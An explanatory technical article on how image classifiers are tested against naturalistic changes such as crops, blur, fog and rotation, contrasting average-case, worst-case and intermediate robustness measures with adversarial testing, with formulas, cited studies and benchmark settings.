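# Measuring how sensitive image classifiers are to naturalistic changes, and how this differs from adversarial testing

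## What counts as a naturalistic change to an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog", "truck" or "coffee mug". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They can be very accurate on new photographs similar to those they were trained on, yet give a different answer after a slight rotation, a colour cast or a little fog that would not confuse a person. Researchers measure this sensitivity by altering test images and counting the errors. Some apply the kinds of change that cameras, weather and photo software already produce. Others compute a change designed to make the particular classifier under test fail, which is the core of adversarial testing. Error rates from the two approaches can differ enormously, so a reader has to know which changes the tester allowed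 and how the tester chose among them.

### Classifiers and the images that test them

For each image, the network computes one number per category. A final step, the softmax, turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to one, and the category with the highest score is the top-1 prediction. Top-1 error is the share of test images on which that prediction is wrong. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct category is not among the five highest scores. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes top-5 error as the main criterion of the ImageNet competition.

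ImageNet is the standard collection of test photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version most papers use, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, all from Flickr and other search engines. Each image has exactly one label. Some categories are narrow, including 120 dog breeds. CIFAR-10 is much smaller and has broader categories. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, one of which is "dog".

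Three families of network come up often. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into larger patterns. This design became dominant after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a top-1 error of 39.7% with the network now known as AlexNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines them through attention, an operation that weighs every patch against every other. CLIP-type models learn from pictures paired with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". OpenAI's original CLIP learned from 400 million such pairs, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

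### Augmentation, from training practice to test

Augmentation means making altered copies of the training images, by cropping, mirroring, shifting or recolouring them, and giving each copy the label of its original. Krizhevsky reports that it lowered the test error of one baseline convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 18% to 11%.

Data augmentation assumes that an altered image keeps its original label, so the same alterations can also be used for testing. The tester alters images the network was not trained on and checks whether its predictions match the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this on a large scale with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. *Image Augmentation as Test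 Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the idea to image search, using rotations, flips and edits made by generative models.

A network's training may include the same operation later used to test it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on their corruptions but allowed ordinary cropping, though they acknowledged that it overlaps with one of their tests. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021), Drenkow, Sani and colleagues found that 18 of the 53 studies they reviewed used corruptions in training. In 10 of those, the training corruptions seemed to match the test corruptions, which they thought probably made the assessment unfair. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) addresses this problem by training one model with zoom and brightness changes like those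 in the test and another without them, and basing its conclusions about robustness on the second.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular classifier fail, usually with a small limit on how much pixel values may change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contrasts it with ordinary data augmentation, which uses transformations expected in the test set. The paper describes adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally but useful because they expose flaws.

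Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values and $\delta$ for the change. A common limit is the max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, under which no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. To use up that allowance effectively, the attacker borrows a tool from training. A network learns by reducing a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with label $y$. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight. The attacker computes how it responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

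$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a linear unit multiplies $n$ pixel values by weights of average size $m$ and sums the results. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this shift grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has many thousands. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

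Their experiments on MNIST, small images of handwritten digits, support this. One network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Training on random noise within the same limit hardly helped (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), while training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. *Parseval Networks* (2017) defines the adversarial example more generally as the image with the highest loss among all those within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The formula approximates that image in one step.

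### Naturalistic perturbations and some hard cases

A naturalistic perturbation is a change to an image that could plausibly result from varying the scene, photographing it or processing the image, and that leaves the correct label unchanged. Drenkow and colleagues sort these changes by whether they come from the environment (weather, lighting, objects in the way), the sensor (noise, blur, lens distortion) or rendering (compression, filters). Whether the label is unchanged depends on human judgement, and *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) requires that people still classify the altered image correctly.

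A 5-degree tilt clearly counts as naturalistic, since people often hold cameras crooked. A limit on pixel changes is the wrong test here because, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, people see a slightly rotated image as similar to the original even though the two can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

A 90-degree tilt is harder to judge. It can plausibly occur in a phone picture with the wrong orientation setting, or in aerial photographs, which have no fixed "up". Whether it changes the label depends on the classes, since a mug on its side is still a mug but a capital N becomes a Z. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees help in most classification tasks and warns against large angles where the classes include 6 and 9.

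Whether an object is still recognizable after a crop removes half of it depends largely on which half is removed. The front half of a dog is plainly a dog. The digit 8, pushed half out of the frame, can look like a 3, so the training recipe in *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) leaves out horizontal shifts for house numbers. Covering part of the image raises the same problem. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) includes among its "naturalistic modifications" a black square whose side runs up to 80% of the image height, enough to hide 64% of the image. A failure at that setting is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier, because the square may hide the features that identify the object.

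A warm lamp or poor white balance can slightly shift the hue of a ripe tomato in a photo. A larger shift makes the tomato green, which is acceptable if the category is "tomato" but not if it is "ripe tomato". If the shift makes it blue, people will probably still call it a tomato, but the change is implausible because ordinary photography does not produce blue tomatoes.

Fog is plausible at any density, but it counts as naturalistic only up to a certain severity (the strength of the change), which only human viewers can determine. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. If the fog is dense enough, the whole image is grey and the object can't be identified.

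A diffusion model, a generative network that makes images by removing noise, can turn a photograph of a dog into a similar but different one. The new image still fits the CIFAR-10 label "dog", but its ImageNet label might be "whippet", and a slightly heavier head may suggest another of the 120 breeds, or no breed at all. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of generated images, makes preserving the intended class a basic requirement and filters out images that no longer show it. Even careful work can produce unsuitable images. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a manual check of 100 images with high-level alterations found that 18% were noise or otherwise undesirable.

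A naturalistic change need not be common. Drenkow and colleagues define non-adversarial robustness in terms of rare conditions, such as snow in Florida, that can still occur in the environment the classifier was built for. They distinguish these conditions from a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is later used on. Their example of a shift is a street-sign classifier moved to another country, where the signs and their languages are different.

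### The kind of change and the way of choosing it

Whether a perturbation is naturalistic depends on the kind of change, while whether it is adversarial depends mostly on how somebody chose it. A 10-degree rotation that a tester picked because it fools the classifier is both. It is clearer to treat the kind of change and the method of choosing it as separate decisions.

A change to an image may be pixel noise, which alters pixel values but not the framing or scene; a photographic change, such as blur, rotation, cropping or recolouring; or a change of scene content, meaning the background, the weather, the pose or the object itself. *ImageNet-E* (2023), which edits an object's background, size, position and direction, belongs mainly to the last group. The groups are not sharply separated. For example, fog drawn over a finished photograph is closer to a photographic change than fog that a generative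 model builds into the scene.

The tester can then choose changes at random or by search. "At random" here includes fixed lists, such as the five strengths in ImageNet-C, and means that the tester chooses without consulting the classifier's answers. In a search, the tester uses those answers, or their gradients, to find and keep changes that cause errors. Searches can also alter scene content. For example, *NatADiff* (2025) uses a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards realistic pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

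| Kind of change | Chosen at random | Chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Gaussian noise at five strengths (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | Gradient-sign perturbation (Goodfellow and colleagues) |
| Photographic change | A random rotation and shift (Engstrom and colleagues) | The most harmful rotation and shift on a grid (Engstrom and colleagues) |
| Scene content | Generated snow at set strengths (Dünkel and colleagues) | Generated image steered towards an error (*NatADiff*) |

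The middle row is the most instructive because the same team ran the tests in both cells on the same classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. Random draws from that range lowered accuracy by up to 30%. They then tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and counted an image as failed if any of them caused an error. By that measure, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A claim such as "the model has 3% accuracy under rotation" therefore means little unless it also states how the rotations were chosen.

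The same researchers found that resistance to small pixel changes and resistance to rotations are largely unrelated. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected that most defences had been tested only against attacks that changed pixels within small limits, and proposed a test with a broader range of attacks.

Some tests fall between naturalistic and adversarial testing. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* set the strength of each natural change so that the classifier's accuracy dropped to a chosen level. The test therefore depended on the classifier, although it did not search for a change that would make the classifier fail on each image.

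### The two quantities in symbols

Hendrycks and Dietterich contrasted two measures. Let $f$ be the classifier, let $(x,y)$ be an image and its label drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and let $c$ be a corruption drawn from a collection $C$. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

and adversarial robustness, in their formulation, is the minimum

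$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $b$ is a small budget for the size of the change. Read literally, the minimum picks one $\delta$ for all images at once. Attackers normally compute a separate one for each image, as in the gradient-sign formula, and this is the more severe test.

The contrast also changes two things together. The expectation runs over blur, snow and the like, the minimum over small additions to pixel values, so kind and way of choosing move in step. To isolate the way of choosing, one has to keep a single set $T$ of allowed changes, together with a perturbation distribution $P$ over it, the rule that gives the range and probability of every parameter:

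$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))=y\}\big],\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))=y\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. $A_{\text{avg}}$ is accuracy under a random change. $A_{\text{worst}}$ is the share of images classified correctly under every allowed change, which the grid search over rotations estimates. The choice of $P$ must be justified separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their probabilities to approximate real-world frequencies, but Drenkow and colleagues object that the benchmark's scores weight all conditions equally, even though some are far rarer than others.

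### Other names for the same things

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "common corruptions" for changes that can be severe, and they score a classifier on its accuracy against the true label. They use "common perturbations" for slight changes, such as a picture sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and they score whether the prediction stays the same, so a classifier that labels a dog as a cat in every frame gets a perfect score.

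Liu and colleagues use "common perturbations" more widely, for nine everyday edits including fog, frost and glass blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich list as corruptions. CNS-Bench uses "nuisance shifts" for 14 changes of weather or visual style that a diffusion model produces and that should not change the class. The meaning of "natural" varies most. *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* uses it for the differences between similar frames of real video. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) uses "natural robustness" where there is no intentional attack, while the "natural adversarial" images in *NatADiff* come from such an attack and are natural only in how they look.

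## Deciding between average-case and worst-case measurement

After choosing which changes to allow, a tester can measure two kinds of sensitivity. Average-case sensitivity is the failure rate under random changes. It estimates how often errors will occur in ordinary use, provided the distribution of changes resembles ordinary use. Worst-case sensitivity is whether any allowed change causes a failure. It shows whether someone looking for an error could find one, but not how often other users would encounter it.

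*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference between average-case and worst-case measurement with two inputs. The classifier is right on 99% of the slightly altered versions of input A, but on only 1% of those of input B. Both inputs fail a worst-case test, but a user whose camera adds a little random noise would see errors rarely on A and almost always on B.

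### Opponents, accidents and rare failures

The choice depends first on whether anyone is trying to cause errors. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case measures to security, and probabilities to reliability and safety, where keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. Users of an app that names garden plants aren't trying to fool it, but they do take crooked, badly lit pictures, so its developer needs to know what share of those pictures the app gets wrong. Worst-case measurement suits a filter that blocks banned images, because an uploader can keep cropping and tinting a picture and needs only one version to pass.

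The choice is harder when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a classifier checks whether a railway crossing is clear, and is wrong on one image in a thousand under realistic fog and glare. At 10,000 checks a day, that means ten errors a day. A worst-case test is little help here, because it doesn't distinguish an error that will happen tomorrow from one that would take a million years to occur. The operator needs an accurate estimate of the probability of failure, even when it is very small, and a limit to compare it with. Zhao notes that safety engineers already work this way. They use the probability of failure per demand for a system that acts on request, and the number of failures per unit of time for one that runs continuously. Standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable levels. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. A second sensor may catch the classifier's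 mistake, so the classifier's failure rate is only one input to the safety calculation.

Estimating a small probability by random sampling takes many draws. If one change in a million causes an error, a million draws will produce one failure on average. Zhao describes an alternative called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into less rare stages. The tester first estimates how often a random change brings the classifier fairly close to an error, then how often such changes bring it closer still, and multiplies the results. Three stages with a probability of 1% each give one in a million, and each stage needs only a moderate number of draws.

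Estimating even an ordinary probability for a single image can take a lot of computation. On small networks, Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to get stable estimates from plain sampling. Their more efficient method replaces the classifier near each image with a linear approximation and calculates the share of correct answers directly. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu, 2025) proposes tower robustness, a measure that uses hypothesis testing to ease the same trade-off between computation and precision.

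### How far apart the two can be under pixel noise

For independent random noise on every pixel, a short calculation connects the average case with the worst case. Suppose a two-class linear classifier computes $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and is right about the image $x_0$ as long as $g$ stays positive. The boundary $g(x)=0$ is flat, and its distance from $x_0$ is $r=g(x_0)/\|w\|$.

Now add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points along $w$ affects the answer. That part, $w\cdot\eta/\|w\|$, is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The classifier fails when it falls below $-r$, so the error rate $\mu$ and the distance $r$ determine each other:

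$$\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma),\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes a 1% error rate. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.326$, the boundary is 0.233 away.

The squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a length of about 38.8. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. If the weights are all of similar size, an attacker can reach that error by changing each pixel value by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

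Lowering the error rate under noise does little to close this gap. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary only grows from 0.233 to 0.475. Random noise as short as an attack is harmless. Even noise of total length 1, more than four times the 0.233 distance to the boundary, has a standard deviation of only 0.0026 along $w$, so the boundary is 90 standard deviations away.

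Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. They also measured the gap on a classifier that separated handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest adversarial change had an average length of 0.08. Random noise had to reach 0.97, about the length of the image, before 1% of draws changed the classifier's answer.

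Although neural networks are nonlinear, many behave like linear models near a given image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and looked for the nearest error using projected gradient descent. This attack takes repeated small gradient steps and, after each one, keeps the image within a set distance of the original. For most images, the relationship between the noise level and the distance to the nearest error was close to what a linear model would predict. Training on noisy images and training on adversarial images each improved robustness to both noise and attack, but each method helped more against the type of change used in training.

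The prediction can still be badly wrong for a single image. With noise of $\sigma=0.08$ added to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A noise test therefore can't replace an attack, even for the kind of change that the formula fits best.

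Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. If 1% of the copies are errors at $\sigma=0.1$, that median is at most 0.233, whatever the network's design. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, whereas the linear formula gives the distance from the clean image.

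Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who can change an image only along $m$ random directions out of $n$, but may combine them in the most harmful way. If the decision boundary is flat enough, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as that of an unrestricted attack. An attacker confined to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible. On four networks, including two ImageNet models, the measured lengths averaged within about 10% of this prediction. In one demonstration, the attacker could add only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", but this was enough to make the network misclassify the image as a pineapple, though it looked the same as the original.

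### Why crops, rotations and diffusion variants are different

None of these formulas gives the gap between random and worst-case rotations, because in a rotation one angle determines how every pixel changes. The linear calculation works for noise because each pixel gets a separate random value, and most of those values cancel out. Han and colleagues show that the noise need not be Gaussian, but their extension still requires independence between pixels.

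The factor $\sqrt{n}$ also depends on the attacker being free to change the image in all $n$ directions. An attacker who can only rotate and shift the image controls three numbers (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), and usually cannot reach the nearest error in pixel space. As the angle grows, the image also follows a long, curved path through pixel space that may cross a decision boundary and then cross back, so an approximation based on the boundary near the original image is of little use for predicting errors along that path.

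Diffusion variants start from Gaussian noise with many independent values, which the diffusion model turns into a picture through many nonlinear steps. The isoperimetric inequality still applies to the noise, but a short distance between two noise samples has no fixed relation to the pixel distance between the resulting pictures or to how different they look. The second picture may no longer deserve the same label as the first.

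For these changes the tester has to measure the average case and the worst case separately. With only three parameters, the tester can search for the worst case by trying a fine grid of combinations, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations and shifts. A grid search over 150,528 pixel values would be infeasible.

### Worst-of-k

The simplest measure between the two extremes is worst-of-k. The tester draws $k$ random changes for each image and counts the image as failed if at least one causes an error. If each independent draw fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

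$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent draw has a failure probability of $p=0.05$, 20 draws produce at least one failure 64% of the time, and 100 draws do so 99.4% of the time. A worst-of-$k$ score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing $k$.

The formula applies to a single image, so using a classifier's average failure rate across images can be very misleading. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 5% of random changes. The first has a 5% chance of failing on each change to any image, so its worst-of-20 failure rate is 64%. The second fails on every change to one image in twenty and never on the others, so its worst-of-20 failure rate is still 5%. Comparing the average and worst-of-20 rates therefore helps show whether failures are spread across all images or concentrated in a few.

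Worst-of-k suits situations where $k$ corresponds to a real quantity. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions unsophisticated attackers who try random noise by brute force instead of computing a perturbation. If the system locks such an attacker out after 20 attempts, worst-of-20 is the natural score. The draws must be independent, though, which rules out neighbouring video frames.

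How well worst-of-k approximates the true worst case depends on how rare the harmful changes are. If one rotation in a thousand causes an error, the tester needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding an error. For short pixel noise, no practical number of draws is enough, as the figure of 90 standard deviations above shows.

### The q-norm of the loss

Counting errors ignores how wrong the classifier was. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, start instead from the loss, written $\ell$ here, and combine its values over random changes $t$ drawn from $P$:

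$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[\ell(f(t(x)),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$, the score is the average loss. As $q$ grows, large losses count for more, and the score approaches the largest loss. Suppose the loss is 1 on 1% of draws and 0 on the rest. The score is then $0.01^{1/q}$, which is 0.01 at $q=1$, 0.63 at $q=10$ and 0.955 at $q=100$.

The measure is hard to estimate by plain sampling when $q$ is large, because it depends on rare draws that the sample may miss. Rice and colleagues therefore start with ordinary random changes and gradually shift the sampling towards those with a high loss. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one change to the next in small random steps and accepts or rejects each step according to a target distribution. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

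The correction was large for pixel noise on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Plain sampling and the new method agreed at $q=1$, with a loss of 0.453. At $q=1000$, plain sampling gave 1.2, the new method gave 5.0, and a gradient attack reached 18.1. The choice of $q$ also affected which network looked best. A network trained on adversarial images had a higher average loss (0.733) than the ordinary one, but by $q=10$ its loss was lower.

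The same researchers tried flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight rescaling and crops of up to four pixels. The average loss was again about 0.45, but plain sampling reached 3.9 at $q=1000$, and the largest losses found averaged only 5.6. Random draws came much closer to the worst case than they did for pixel noise, as one would expect with so few parameters. Part of this closeness may come from the method, since a full search might have found larger losses than the sampling did.

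The weakness of the q-norm is that nobody knows which $q$ to choose. Robey, Chamon and colleagues object in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) that the value of $q$ has no clear relationship to the robustness it represents. They make the same objection to a similar measure that averages exponentials of the loss, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats both objections. An operator can say that one failure in a thousand is acceptable, but has no comparable reason to prefer $q=10$ to $q=50$.

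### Tolerating failure on a stated share of changes

Robey and colleagues propose a parameter that an operator can interpret. Under their probabilistic robustness, an image fails only if the classifier is wrong on more than a share $\rho$ of the random changes. The score for a whole test set is the share of images that fail:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{t\sim P}\big[f(t(x))\neq y\big]>\rho\,\Big]$$

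With $\rho=0.02$, Han and colleagues' input A passes, because the classifier is wrong on only 1% of its altered versions, and input B fails. At $\rho=0$, an input fails if the classifier has any positive probability of being wrong on its altered versions. This is almost the same as worst-case testing, except that a search can also find changes that random drawing has no chance of producing. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of the disadvantages of worst-case methods, and that it is reasonable to disregard those changes when nobody is looking for them.

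Other authors call the success probability itself "probabilistic robustness". Zhao defines it for one image as the probability that the prediction for an altered version matches the prediction for the original. This equals one minus the flip rate, which is the share of altered images on which the prediction changes.

The table applies the different measures to a single image, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

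| Failure chance per draw | Worst-of-20 | q-norm, $q=10$ | q-norm, $q=100$ | Verdict at $\rho=2\%$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.398 | 0.912 | passes | fails |
| 1% | 18% | 0.631 | 0.955 | passes | fails |
| 5% | 64% | 0.741 | 0.970 | fails | fails |
| 50% | almost 100% | 0.933 | 0.993 | fails | fails |

At $q=100$ the score hardly changes while the failure chance rises 5,000-fold. The threshold $\rho$ is easier to explain but crude, since an image with a failure chance of 1.9% passes and one with 2.1% fails. It also ignores failures within the tolerated share. Where those matter, Zhao points to tail measures such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst share of draws. If 1% of draws have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average over the worst 5% is 0.2, but the image still passes a rule that tolerates failure on 5%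 of draws.

### When the perturbation distribution is a guess

Every measure so far except the worst case depends on the perturbation distribution, which testers often choose for convenience. That choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of photographs tilted by less than 5 degrees, 5% of those tilted by 5 to 15 degrees, and 20% of those tilted by 15 to 30 degrees. If all angles up to 30 degrees are equally likely, it fails on about 12% of photographs. If 90% of real photographs fall in the first group, 8% in the second and 2% in the third, the same classifier fails on 1.7%.

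Wang and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on probabilistic robustness. Those studies expect the tester to justify a distribution for each application, which Wang and colleagues consider often infeasible. Their alternative, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, replaces the single distribution $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of admissible ones and takes the lowest accuracy that any of them gives:

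$$A_{\text{np}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))=y\}\big]\Big]$$

The result can't be higher than the average-case accuracy under any distribution in the set $\mathcal{P}$, or lower than the worst-case accuracy. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every possible distribution, the result equals the worst-case accuracy, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful change. The tester still has to judge which distributions are plausible, but that judgement is easier to defend than a claim to know the right one.

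To estimate this quantity, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to produce harmful noise distributions, each a mixture of a few Gaussians, within a limit on pixel changes. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel value, one CIFAR-10 classifier kept 97% of its originally correct predictions under uniform noise, 76% under the learned distribution, and none under the strongest attack. A standard test with uniform noise would therefore have missed the much greater damage that other random noise within the same limit can do.

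The 76% is the lowest value that the training found, not a guaranteed minimum, and there are signs that lower values exist. In theory, a distribution that can adapt to each image should reduce accuracy at least as much as one that cannot. But in the experiments, accuracy was 84% under the version that adapted to the image and 73% under the version that ignored it. Longer training also kept lowering the estimate in a small follow-up test. The experiments covered only noise added to pixels. For rotations or colour changes, a tester could apply the same idea more simply by scoring the classifier under several plausible distributions and reporting the lowest result.

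### A short decision procedure

1. Ask whether anyone benefits from an error and can influence the image. If so, measure the worst case over everything that person can change. If they can only make a limited number of blind attempts, use worst-of-k with that number.
2. If there is no opponent, write down the perturbation distribution and the evidence for it, such as tilt angles from real photographs, and measure the average case.
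3. If single failures are costly, fix the tolerable failure rate before testing and plan enough draws to detect failures that rare. If each image has to be reliable by itself, also report the share of images whose failure rate exceeds $\rho$.
4. If the evidence supports several distributions, report the lowest accuracy among them. Keep the results for each severity too, so that others can apply their own weights.
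5. Use the q-norm to compare classifiers when the size of the loss matters, and show several values of $q$, because the ranking may change.
6. If both accidents and attacks are possible, run both tests and report the two numbers separately.

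## Building a test from crops, colour changes, blur and rotation

Many naturalistic changes need no generative model. A short program can load each test photograph, choose a rotation angle or blur width at random, apply the change with a standard image library, and pass the result to the classifier. But two libraries may use the same name for different operations, and a coding mistake can cause errors that look like a weakness of the classifier.

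### What each change does to the pixels

A crop keeps a window of the photograph and enlarges it to the size the classifier expects. If the window's side is a share $r$ of the original side, $r^2$ of the area remains and everything in it looks $1/r$ times as large. Cropping with $r = 0.9$ removes 19% of the picture, while $r = 0.7$ removes 51%, which may include part of the object. Training crops are often harsher. By default, the random crop in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, keeps anything from 8% to 100% of the area.

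Colour jitter combines up to four changes. With pixel values $x$ between 0 and 1, the usual formulas are

$$\text{brightness: } x'=bx,\qquad \text{contrast: } x'=\mu+c(x-\mu)$$

$$\text{saturation: } x'=g+s(x-g),\qquad \text{hue: } H'=H+\varphi$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean value of the image, $g$ is the grey value of the pixel, and $H$ is its hue, an angle on the colour wheel. The software then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

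Brightening merges the lightest tones into plain white. Lowering contrast loses information through rounding, so at $c=0.05$ the usual 256 levels shrink to about 13. Setting saturation to zero removes all colour, while a hue shift changes the colours but keeps the differences between them. Brightness factors change the light more than their values suggest, because stored pixel values aren't proportional to light. Light is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2, so $b=0.7$ leaves about 46% of the light, a little over one photographic stop darker, and $b=0.3$ leaves about 7%, almost four stops darker.

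Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where the weight at distance $d$ is proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. It removes fine detail first. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 73% of their contrast at $\sigma=1$, 29% at $\sigma=2$ and 6% at $\sigma=3$, so a dog's fur loses its texture well before the dog loses its outline. Motion blur averages pixels along a line, as happens when a camera moves during the exposure. It smears detail in the direction of movement and leaves edges parallel to the movement sharp.

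To rotate an image by $\theta$, the software goes through the pixels of the new image and looks up where each one came from. With coordinates $(u',v')$ measured from the centre, the source position is

$$u=u'\cos\theta+v'\sin\theta,\qquad v=-u'\sin\theta+v'\cos\theta$$

Rotation removes the corners of the photograph and the usual relation between "up" in the image and "up" in the scene, but little else.

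Two published sets of values give a rough idea of how large these changes can be. The machine-learning package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code with all its settings. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) lists three levels for each of 42 changes.

| Change | ImageNet-C code, levels 1 to 5 | VLM-RobustBench, low, mid, high |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | multiplies by 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, or by 1.3, 1.7, 2.5 |
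| Contrast, $c$ | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, or 1.3, 1.8, 3.0 |
| Saturation, $s$ | 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5, 20 | 0.5, 0.1, 0, or 1.5, 2.5, 4.0 |
| Hue shift | not included | 10°, 40°, 90° |
| Gaussian blur, pixels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Motion blur kernel, pixels | 21, 31, 31, 31, 41 | 5, 9, 15 |
| Rotation | not included | 5°, 15°, 30° |
| JPEG quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 50, 20 |

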